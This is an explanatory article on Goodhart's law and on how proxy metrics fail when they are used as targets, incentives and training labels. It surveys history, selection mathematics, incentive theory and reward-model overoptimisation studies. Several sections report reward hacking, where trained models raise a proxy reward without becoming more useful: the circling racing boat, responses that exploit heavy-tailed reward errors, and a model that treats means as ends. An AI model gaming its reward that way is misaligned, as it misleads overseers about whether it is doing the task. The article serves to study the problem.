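# Proxy metrics reused as targets, incentives and training labels: how feedback loops form in deployed systems

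## What are proxies, targets, incentives and training labels?

A proxy metric is a quantity that an organisation measures in place of the outcome it wants, often because that outcome is slow to appear, hard to check or impossible to measure directly. For example, schools count examination passes as a proxy for learning, and websites count clicks as a proxy for reader satisfaction. Scholars of management, psychology and economics have warned since at least the 1950s that a proxy can lose its connection with the outcome once people act on it. The warning now also applies to statistical models, because organisations train them on the same numbers they already use to run teams and pay staff.

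An imaginary software company runs a help desk. When a customer reports a problem, the desk's software opens a ticket and an agent replies. The agent marks the ticket "resolved" when he or she thinks the problem is solved, and the software does so automatically if the customer doesn't reply for five days. The company wants to solve its customers' problems, but it can't observe directly whether it has, so it counts resolved tickets. Suppose the desk receives 1,000 tickets in a week and marks 850 of them resolved. Calling every customer might show that 700 of those 850 problems were solved, and that the other 150 customers had given up or found a workaround. Of the 150 tickets still open, perhaps 30 concern faults that an agent has fixed, and are open only because the customer's thank-you note reopened them. The proxy (tickets marked resolved) is 85% and the outcome (problems solved) is 73%,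 with errors in both directions.

### One number in four roles

At first, the resolved rate is used only for reporting. The head of support reads it on Monday, notices a dip after a software update and asks what broke. Nobody's pay or plans depend on the figure, so agents have little reason to care how any one ticket counts, though they may still have some. V. F. Ridgway, an early critic of performance measurement, held that staff tend to see even a measure kept purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job, according to Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*.

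A target is a level or direction of the proxy that the organisation aims for and uses to make decisions. Say the desk must resolve 90% of tickets within a week. To reach that target, the team leader moves staff to the busy hours, writes template answers for common faults and drops a slow second check. These changes raise the percentage, but only some of them also help customers.

An incentive is pay, promotion, revenue, ranking or a penalty that depends on the proxy. If every agent above 90% earns a quarterly bonus, each agent has a personal reason to raise the number by pressing the button on each ticket. A target can easily become an incentive. *An Appropriate Use of Metrics*, an essay on managing software teams, describes how managers can easily track progress by a number that stands in for a well-explained goal, and how many organisations then tie that number to individual performance.

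A training label is the recorded value that a model learns to predict or to make more likely. When the help desk builds a model to suggest replies, its engineers need examples of success for the model to learn from. They choose the "resolved" column as the label because the database has it for every past ticket. The training software then uses those values even if every agent and manager has forgotten about them.

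These uses place different demands on a measure. *Why Measure Performance?* (Behn, 2003) lists eight reasons public managers measure performance, including evaluating, budgeting, motivating and learning, and concludes that no single measure suits all eight. A help desk that uses one number in four ways is ignoring that conclusion. The four uses can also reinforce one another.

### How a model uses a label

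A supervised model learns from past cases with recorded answers. Each old ticket supplies the customer's message, the agent's reply and a label *y*, which is 1 if the ticket ended as resolved and 0 if it did not. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written as θ. It uses the message and the reply to compute a probability *p* that the label is 1. The training software then computes a penalty for the error, commonly −log *p* when *y* = 1 and −log(1 − *p*) when *y* = 0. If *p* is 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 when the label is 1 and about 2.3 when it is 0. The software averages the penalties over all the tickets to get J(θ), and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Once in service, the model scores several candidate replies to a new message and shows the agent the one with the highest *p*.

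Nothing in J(θ) refers to the customer's fault. If a ticket closed because the customer gave up, its label is 1, and the reply that drove the customer away enters the data as a good example. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, point out that training consists by definition in optimising a measure, so that the worry about turning measures into targets applies to machine learning from the outset. (Machine-learning texts often call the label itself the "target", which invites confusion with a manager's target.)

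A reward-trained model receives a score, or reward, for what it produces. At the help desk, it would write the reply itself and receive a reward of 1 if the ticket ended as resolved and 0 otherwise. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make replies with higher rewards more likely. Waiting five days for each label would be slow, so engineers often train a second model to predict the label and use its prediction as the reward. The difference from supervised learning matters because a reward-trained model can arrive at behaviour that no past record contains. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026), a trade explainer, gives the example of a simulated racing boat that collected bonuses by driving in circles and never finished the race.

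One routine that keeps such models in use is retraining, which means repeating the training with newer data, say every month, and replacing the old model with the new one. In many of the new tickets, agents sent what the old model suggested, so its suggestions become part of the data used to train the next model.

An A/B test is an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product. The help desk might randomly route 5,000 tickets to agents who see the old model's suggestions and another 5,000 to agents who see the new model's. If the resolved rates are 84% and 86%, the difference of two percentage points is nearly three times its standard error of about 0.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Random assignment makes the two groups alike in everything but the model, so the company can conclude that the new model raised the resolved rate, but it still doesn't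 know how many problems the new model solved. A company that adopts whichever version scores higher is using the proxy as a target for its product decisions, however careful the statistics.

A few more terms describe what can go wrong. Gaming means raising the proxy without serving the outcome, such as by closing a ticket and asking the customer to open a new one. The Goodhart effect occurs when selecting on a proxy or acting on it weakens its link to the outcome, which can happen without gaming. Drift is a gap between proxy and outcome that widens over time, such as from 12 points this year at the help desk to 20 the next. A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's decisions affect the data its owners use to judge or retrain it.

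### The first statements of the problem

Ridgway's 1956 paper, *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, describes cases very similar to the help desk example. In the accounting scholar James Martin's summary, a public employment agency judged its interviewers by the number of interviews they held, so they rushed the interviews, and very few applicants found work. Investigators at a law enforcement agency had a quota of eight cases a month, and towards the end of the month they picked easy cases while more urgent ones waited. Ridgway also doubted that using several measures or a composite score would solve the problem. With several measures, people have to guess how much of one to trade for another. After the Air Force used a composite score, morale fell and antagonism arose between crews. Ridgway objected to the indiscriminate use of performance measures, but he called the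 measures themselves "undoubtedly useful" in a passage quoted in Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”*.

*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), by the American psychologist Donald Campbell, discusses the statistics governments use to judge social programmes. It contains what is now called Campbell's law: the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Either can happen without the other. A support agent who falsely marks a ticket resolved corrupts the record, while one who hurries a confused customer off the line damages the service, though the record may still be accurate.

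Campbell described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. He proposed his laws for the United States at least, and thought the large literature on Soviet factories' production goals suggested that the problem may be universal. His best comparison came from Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He reasoned that votes had always decided jobs, money and power, whereas nobody had based political decisions on the census until recently. The census and the cost-of-living index seemed to him to be exceptions, relatively immune to distortion, and he urged researchers to find out why. He counted the cost-of-living index among the statistics already established in political decisions, so he evidently did not think that heavy use must ruin an indicator.

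In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr gives the example of universities, which hope that professors will teach well but reward them mainly for publishing research. Kerr's argument, unlike Campbell's, does not require the measure to become less accurate. The publication count may stay accurate, and the university will still get research when it hoped for teaching, because it rewarded research from the start. His argument assumes that rewards work, so an organisation that managed to reward what it hoped for should get more of it.

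Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the money supply, which has narrower and broader measures called monetary aggregates. Each bank targeted the aggregate that had moved most steadily with national income in money terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the targeted aggregates. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England according to Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*, told a conference in Sydney that a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once policymakers try to use it for control. He later recalled in an encyclopedia entry, reposted online as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), that he had intended the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" and had based it on only limited observation.

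Goodhart conceded that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed these relationships anyway, so his useful evidence is the comparison between targeted and untargeted aggregates. Later work supported it. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports a study of several developed economies in which the targeted aggregate behaved differently from the others in each country. Some of that difference may come from how central banks chose their targets. If a bank picks the aggregate with the steadiest record, part of that steadiness is probably luck that won't continue after the choice is made.

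The regularities Goodhart had in mind were real. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) illustrates this with wedding rings. Ring sales may well predict births a year or so later, but if a government restricted them to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings. The paper also quotes a more sober version of the law by Goodhart, which is much weaker than a prediction of collapse. In it, Goodhart states that past relationships depended on the policy aims of their period and offer "no guarantee of their exact continuation" if the policy changes.

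In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas gave the related argument a theoretical basis. People take current policy into account when they make decisions, so a relationship estimated from their past behaviour depends on the policy at the time, and economists cannot use it to forecast what a different policy would do. The standard example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency of inflation to be high when unemployment was low. Some economists had taken it to mean that governments could choose a combination of inflation and unemployment. The help desk's manager could make the same mistake. In the help desk's records, tickets that get a reply within the first hour usually end well, so the manager orders agents to reply to every ticket within an hour. Agents comply by sending "we are looking into it", and an early reply no longer predicts that a ticket will end well.

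Lucas was criticising a method of forecasting, and the problem he identified can be addressed by modelling how people decide and predicting how they will respond to the new policy. Because Lucas's critique allows for this solution, Steele calls Goodhart's law the more pessimistic of the two. Goodhart thought his law contained the core of Lucas's critique and went somewhat further, because it also covers the authorities' own conduct. After announcing a target, they may overlook manipulation so they can claim success.

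Writers disagree about whether Campbell or Goodhart came first. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence", and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) says that the two men noticed the problem independently, but that Campbell did so first. Jeff Rodamar, who has argued for Campbell's priority, traces Campbell's formulations back to 1969. The order of the two men's famous papers depends on whether one counts presentation or print. Campbell presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, before Goodhart spoke in Sydney, but it appeared in print in December 1976, after Goodhart's. Campbell's earlier formulations favor his claim, though Ridgway preceded both men by more than a decade.

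The best-known version of Goodhart's law today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities. She was restating a remark by Keith Hoskin, who had published a similar formula the year before. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) had already credited Goodhart with the general lesson that a statistic reliable for observation gives false readings when used for control. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* notes that Strathern was writing about examinations. She observed that the more universities come to expect an upper-second-class degree, the less the grade distinguishes one student from another. That can happen even if every student has earned the grade.

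Strathern's version is broader than Goodhart's, since it applies to any measure and needs no statistical relationship, and more absolute, since it drops his "tend to". Even read literally, it describes only what happens to the quality of the measure, not what happens to the outcome. Suppose the help desk adopts its 90% target and the agents respond both by fixing more faults and by closing more tickets too early. The resolved rate becomes a worse guide to customers' problems, even though fewer customers are left with a problem. Thomas and Uminsky use Strathern's wording to criticise the reliance on metrics in AI, but they too stop short of rejecting metrics altogether. Pressure on a proxy can help or harm the outcome, depending on the case, and *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes recent attempts to state mathematically when it does each.

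## Why does selecting on a proxy weaken its link to the outcome?

Selecting on a proxy means keeping the cases that score highest on it. For example, a company might hire the applicants with the best test results, or a program might send the reply that a model rates highest. The proxy usually predicts the outcome less well among the selected cases than among all the cases.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four kinds, according to what breaks the link between proxy and outcome.

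A regressional effect comes from noise in the proxy. If the help desk gives a prize to the agent with the week's highest resolved rate, the winner is probably good at the job but probably also drew easy tickets, so that rate will tend to fall the next week. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental kind of effect because every inexact proxy contains some noise, and picking high scores also picks cases where the noise happened to be high.

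An extremal effect occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the proxy and the outcome. For example, wind speed tends to increase with height near the ground, but this relationship changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. An engineer who has measured the wind only from low towers might wrongly conclude that more height always brings more wind, and choose the tallest mast available.

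A causal effect occurs when the people who use a proxy change the system they measured. Wind speed is a good guide to where a windmill will generate power, but a company that builds hundreds of windmills in one valley slows the wind there. The company can therefore overestimate how much power they will generate, even if its original measurements and its understanding of them were perfect.

An adversarial effect occurs when someone else acts on the proxy for their own ends. In the usual example, which may be invented, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

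Only adversarial Goodhart effects require a person to react. Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, and causal effects require the organisation itself to act. An organisation could therefore still face Goodhart effects even if its staff were perfectly honest, or if its software chose among options nobody had tampered with. The effects can also combine, as when someone games a proxy by pushing it into a range where it was never reliable.

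### The additive model

The simplest model of a proxy is M = G + e, where M is the proxy, G is the outcome and e is an error. Suppose G and e are independent and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A score of 4 could come from an outcome of 4 with no error, an outcome of 0 with an error of 4, or something in between. Large values are rare in a normal distribution, so the score is more likely to come from two moderate values than from one large one. An outcome of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as an outcome of 4 with no error. The expected outcome at a score of M is M/2, so a score of 4 predicts an outcome of 2.

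More generally, the expected outcome is the score multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)), the outcome's share of the total variance. If the error's variance were a quarter of the outcome's, the expected outcome for a score of 4 would be 3.2.

In this model, a case with a score of 4 has an outcome below 4 on average. A case with a score of 6 is still a better choice than one with a score of 4, so selecting on the proxy never does harm. The correlation between proxy and outcome, however, shrinks from 0.71 across all cases towards zero among the top ones, whose scores are so close together that the differences between them predict little.

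Now let one case in a thousand have an error of exactly +10, perhaps because of a fault in the recording software. Across all cases the correlation barely moves, from 0.71 to 0.69, so a routine check would probably miss the fault. The picture is very different among the cases with high scores:

| Cases with a score above | Share with the +10 error | Average outcome if no case had the +10 error | Average outcome with the +10 errors |
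|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 30% | 2.21 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 83% | 2.68 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 99% | 3.15 | 0.03 |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 4.12 | 0.06 |

An ordinary case scores above 8 about eight times in a billion. A faulty case scores above 8 whenever its outcome is above −2, and 98% of faulty cases meet that condition. Nearly all the cases above 8 are therefore faulty, and their expected outcome is about 0.06, hardly better than a random pick. The best threshold is about 3.5, where the average outcome is 1.7, so a moderately selective organisation does much better than a very selective one.

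The fall in this example is temporary because the faulty cases all have the same error. A faulty case can score above 12 only if its outcome is above 2, so the average outcome climbs back to 2.4. It would not recover if harder selection kept turning up cases with larger errors. Whether that happens depends on the tail of the error distribution, the part that holds the extreme values. A light tail, like that of the normal distribution, thins out exponentially or faster, while a heavy tail, like that of financial returns, thins out more slowly than any exponential. When the outcome and an independent error both have normal tails, a very high score most likely reflects both a good outcome and a lucky error, so harder selection still improves the average outcome, but by less than the scores suggest. When the error has the heavier tail, a very high score most likely comes from a single enormous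 error, and harder selection loses the gains from milder selection.

### What the theorems add

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove versions of this effect for several distributions. They select the fraction of cases with the highest proxy values, then study how the expected outcome and the correlation between proxy and outcome change within that fraction as it shrinks towards zero. In all but one of their theorems, the proxy's error is independent of the outcome.

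If the outcome and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation vanishes extremely slowly as selection tightens, and the outcome keeps improving. If the outcome is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error has an exponential tail, selection helps up to a point and then has no further effect. This has been called a weak Goodhart's law. If the outcome has the same uniform distribution but the error follows a power law, which is a heavy-tailed distribution, the expected outcome first rises and then falls back to the average of the unselected cases. The correlation within the top fraction turns negative, which has been called a strong Goodhart's law. This happens because a case with a poor outcome needs a bigger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the bigger the error needed, the more it tends to overshoot. The highest scores therefore belong disproportionately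 to cases with poor outcomes. When the outcome and the error both follow power laws, the proxy remains an excellent guide if the outcome has the heavier tail, but becomes misleading among the highest scores if the error does.

If a proxy has a 0.99 correlation with the outcome and its error follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to select no more strictly than the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of about 0.99995. If the error is normally distributed, their corresponding formula allows selection down to roughly one case in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. An organisation that knows only the correlation can't tell which limit applies.

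Even under the strong law, selection can't do worse on average than a random pick if the error is independent of the outcome, however heavy the error's tail. This is because a case with a better outcome always has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold as a case with a worse one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's last theorem gives an example where the error does depend on the outcome. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the outcome, but its tail is heavier where the outcome is worse. As selection gets stricter, the expected outcome of the selected cases falls without limit.

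They also simulate a recommendation system with a more realistic kind of error. The proxy is an estimate of users' satisfaction that underestimates how much past recommendations will shape what users ask for next. Over 100,000 randomly generated algorithms, proxy and outcome had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the highest proxy scored only 986 on the outcome, while the best available algorithm scored 56,539. The researchers present this result as suggestive because they chose the model and its numbers.

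The main weakness of these theorems is that they assume independence, while real errors often share causes with the outcome. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and redefines the labels. Goodhart's law is now benign if the correlation vanishes but the outcome still goes to its maximum, weak if the outcome stays below its maximum, and strong only if selection drives the outcome to its minimum. The power-law case above, in which the outcome returns to its average, was strong under the 2024 definition and is weak under the new one.

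When outcomes and errors are normally distributed, dependence between them matters little. The expected outcome still rises in proportion to the selection threshold, with a slope equal to Cov(G, M) / Var(M). The theorem requires the outcome to vary more than the error, which guarantees a positive slope. Without that condition, the slope can be negative, but a negative slope means that the proxy and outcome were negatively correlated across all cases before any selection, so there would be no reason to choose that proxy.

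Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example combines a light-tailed outcome with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the outcome is smallest. Selecting on the proxy lowers the expected outcome from 1 to 0, its lowest possible value. The expected outcome falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. So when errors depend on outcomes, a lighter tail doesn't guarantee a safer proxy.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the same question for language models trained on a reward. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward based on how far the model has moved from its starting version, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. Developers hope that keeping the model close to its starting version limits how much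 it can exploit the reward's errors.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy tail, penalizing divergence from the starting model does not prevent a model from earning more reward without becoming more useful. Imagine a model that behaves exactly as before 999 times in 1,000, and otherwise produces a response whose reward is 5,000 points too high. Its average reward rises by about five points, although it is no more useful. With a heavy tail, such responses are common enough under the starting model that making them somewhat more frequent adds little divergence. By producing responses from further out in the tail, a model can raise its average reward without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the outcome and the error in the reward are instead light-tailed and independent, and the outcome has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises the expected outcome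 without limit.

The authors then looked at the tails of two small open reward models. The scores were mostly close to normal, with one ambiguous set, and a deliberate search for absurdly high-scoring text found nothing that would have been worth exploiting. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but the authors doubt that errors are independent in practice. They also show that light tails are not enough without independence. In their counterexample, the outcome is normal with variance 1, while the error has variance 4 when the outcome lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. At very high thresholds nearly every selected case comes from that middle band, so the expected outcome can't rise above 1, however strict the selection. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but cases near the top of the band pass far more often than the rest, which pushes the limit to 1.)

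### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also fail without any noise, when it accurately measures some of what matters and omits the rest. Kerr's universities had this problem because they hoped for good teaching but rewarded research. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. In the model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine maximizes a proxy that covers only some of those attributes.

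Their example is a website that ranks content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and value the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The best allocation is 5 of each, a total of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, the site ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. The total may well rise before it falls below 16, because revenue starts too low.

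The first theorem shows that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. The loss may be modest, as in the website example, where nothing can fall below zero. The second theorem gives the condition for severe loss. Suppose resources are so limited that no attribute can rise or fall forever while the total value stays above some fixed level. Then optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring the total down to any given level or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary, because without it the machine can sometimes pursue an incomplete proxy indefinitely without the total staying low.

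The theorem assumes a machine that optimises to the limit and attributes that compete for the same resources, so it doesn't imply that every incomplete proxy does harm. Every real proxy is incomplete, and many do good. For example, a help desk with idle staff can close more tickets and fix more faults at the same time. The trade-off begins only when the staff are fully occupied.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain the turning point in reinforcement learning, or training on rewards. Each possible way of behaving is represented by a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. Together, these points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward has a direction in which it increases fastest. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, a program that starts inside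 the solid and follows the proxy will at first improve both. When the program reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, and moving in the new direction may reduce the true reward.

Even when a proxy is counted correctly, its relationship with the outcome can reverse once time runs out. For example, a support agent has six hours to resolve tickets. A proper fix takes two hours and a quick closure, which solves nothing, takes one, but both count as one resolved ticket. If the agent adds fixes and quick closures in equal numbers, the count and the number of solved problems rise together until the day is full, at two of each. After that, the count can rise only if quick closures replace fixes. Replacing one fix with two quick closures raises the count from four to five and lowers the number of solved problems from two to one. The count reaches its maximum of six when the agent does only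 quick closures and solves no problems.

The geometry also explains why the reversal doesn't always happen. The smaller the angle between proxy and true reward, the less likely it is that a face will redirect the path so that true reward falls. In experiments on small artificial tasks, such as navigating a grid, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. They made their proxies by blending the true reward with a random one, so this figure doesn't estimate how often real organisations' proxies fail.

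### The reward-model experiment of 2022

The best-known measurement of a proxy failing under optimisation comes from OpenAI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examines how far developers can optimise a language model against a reward model, a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to measure this across the full range of optimisation would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its score, which they called the gold reward, as the outcome.

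The gold model marked which response in each pair it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a GPT-3 language model against each proxy, using reinforcement learning and, separately, best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As they optimised harder, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

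The researchers fitted a simple curve to the results of each method, using *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. For best-of-*n*, the gold score was *d*(α − β*d*), and for reinforcement learning it was *d*(α − β log *d*), where α and β are constants estimated from the data. In both formulas, α represents the initial gain and β how quickly it erodes. Under the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000 and found that it still held, which is stronger evidence for the formula than its fit to the earlier results.

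Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score and reduced the later decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The results come from GPT-3-generation models, and the "true" score was also produced by a model, so the constants don't apply directly to current chatbots and real users.

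In the additive model with independent normal error, the outcome must keep rising with the proxy, so this kind of error can't explain the fall in the gold score, as Gao and colleagues point out. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the outcome, because responses that earn an undeservedly high score may do so through features that people dislike. They also mention the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones they tested did not. Nobody has measured the errors well enough to determine the cause.

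*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one way errors could come to depend on the outcome. People often approve of a step because of what it usually leads to. A help desk supervisor might rate a reply highly because it asks for an error log, which helps an engineer find the fault. A model trained on such ratings may learn to treat the request as a goal in itself and keep asking for logs. The paper constructs an example in which even a slight confusion of means with ends causes the best policy under the learned reward to perform very badly under the true reward. This proves that the problem can occur, but the paper does not establish how often it does.

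Later experiments have largely confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the true score, the curve fitted to reinforcement learning in 2022 also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Such training tends to make responses longer, but correcting for length did not remove the fall.

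Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examine how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data, which the 2022 experiment could not determine. They repeated that experiment's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the maximum gain in true reward grows with √min(log *N*, *K*), where *N* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence developers allow. If *K* grows more slowly than log *N*, developers miss improvements their data could support, and if it grows faster, they risk optimising the proxy's errors.

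The attainable gain grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40% in the theory's leading term. The measured peaks followed the predicted curve closely, but a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted responses that a model had already written, and have not yet tested the law with human judgements or a retrained model.

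## How do people respond when a measure becomes a target or decides their pay?

People who know that a proxy affects their pay or reputation can change their behaviour to raise their score. Some cheat, which is one source of the adversarial Goodhart effects described earlier. Honest people respond too, usually by spending more time on the work the proxy measures. An honest support agent who gets a bonus for resolved tickets may stop writing up recurring faults for the engineers because the write-ups don't count towards the bonus.

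### Paying for one task out of several

Economists study this problem with principal-agent models, in which an employer (the principal) wants work done and a worker (the agent) decides how to do it. In the older models the worker has one task, and the main drawback of incentive pay is that it makes the worker's income depend partly on luck. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several tasks, so incentive pay also affects how the worker divides attention among them.

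Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents argued that a fixed salary would be better, because teachers paid by test scores would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear expression to drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when the opponents would be right.

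Their model assumes that people don't dislike all work. A worker on a fixed wage will willingly work a certain number of hours and divide them as the employer asks. Suppose a support agent is happy to work six hours a day, and the manager asks for four hours on tickets and two on tracing the causes of faults. The manager can count tickets but can't measure the tracing. If the manager then adds a bonus for each ticket, an hour on tickets earns more than an equally tiring hour of tracing. The agent moves all six hours to tickets, and perhaps works a seventh. If the employer gets no value from the job without the unmeasured work, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the ticket count is perfectly accurate and the agent doesn't mind risk.

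This is an extreme case, because every hour can move freely from one task to the other. In a more general version, an extra hour on the measured task displaces only some of the unmeasured work. If the worker is indifferent to risk, the best bonus for a unit of measured work is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ comes from the worker's cost of effort and equals the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. Say an extra hour of drilling is worth 10 to a school and an extra hour on creative thinking is worth 30. If an hour of drilling displaces six minutes of creative thinking, the best bonus is 10 − 3 = 7. If it displaces half an hour, the formula gives 10 − 15 = −5, so the school would want to penalise high scores. Teachers can easily lower their students' scores,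 however, so a penalty would backfire and the school would do best to pay no bonus at all.

The ratio can also be negative. Teaching children to read well may make it easier to teach them to argue well, in which case the best bonus is more than 10. The model therefore leaves the dispute over test-based pay open, because the answer depends on whether drilling crowds out or supports the rest of teaching, and on how much the rest is worth.

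Employers can also divide tasks differently between workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer should give the most easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weaker ones. They cite evidence that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure, and to use independent representatives elsewhere. Similarly, fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned branches typically received no explicit incentive pay. These patterns fit the theory, but firms choose their own contracts, so the patterns may have other causes.

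Customer ratings raise the same problem today. Syracuse University's *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) notes that customers can rate only what they notice right away, and asks whether ratings that affect bonuses lead staff to put friendliness ahead of technical quality. A driver can judge a mechanic's manners immediately but may not learn for months whether the brakes were properly repaired.

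### How much the best bonus can achieve

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its risk and its distortion. Risk is how much luck affects the measure. Distortion is how much the measure encourages a different mix of work from the one the employer wants. A small model without risk shows how much damage distortion alone can do.

The worker divides effort between two tasks, written as e = (e₁, e₂). The outcome is worth f·e = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ to the employer, and the measure is g·e = g₁e₁ + g₂e₂. The burden of effort on the worker is (e₁² + e₂²)/2, so each task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. If the employer pays a bonus of b for each point on the measure, the worker does best by choosing e = b × g. The worker therefore puts effort into each task in proportion to what it adds to the measure, regardless of what it adds to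 the outcome.

The surplus is the value of the outcome minus the cost of the effort, or b(f·g) − b²|g|²/2. It is highest when b = f·g/|g|². At that bonus, the surplus as a share of the ideal is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between f and g. The share is 100% if the tasks' relative weights in the measure match their relative value to the employer, and zero if f and g are at right angles.

Suppose both tasks are equally valuable but the measure counts only one of them, so that f = (1,1) and g = (1,0). The ideal is one unit of effort on each task, which produces an outcome worth 2 at a cost of 1, for a surplus of 1. The best available bonus is 1, and it leads the worker to put one unit of effort into the measured task and none into the other. This produces an outcome worth 1 at a cost of 0.5, so half the surplus is lost even though the employer set the bonus optimally and nobody cheated. If the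 employer then doubles the bonus to improve the outcome, the outcome rises to 2, but so does the worker's cost, which leaves no surplus.

The same arithmetic applies to gaming. If the first task is useful work and the second is gaming, then f = (1,0) and g = (1,1), the best bonus is 0.5, and half the surplus is again lost. But gaming is often easier than working. If it takes a tenth as much effort, the best bonus falls to about 0.09, the employer gets only 9% of the ideal surplus, and the worker does ten times as much gaming as useful work.

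The angle between f and g differs from the correlation between proxy and outcome in past data. Before any bonus, diligent agents may do a lot of both tasks and lazy agents little of either. Counting one task would then predict the total value of an agent's work perfectly, even though the angle in the first example is 45 degrees. A manager who chooses a measure for its good record can therefore choose a badly distorted one, because the record reflects how people divided their time when the measure didn't affect their pay.

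### Thresholds and rising targets

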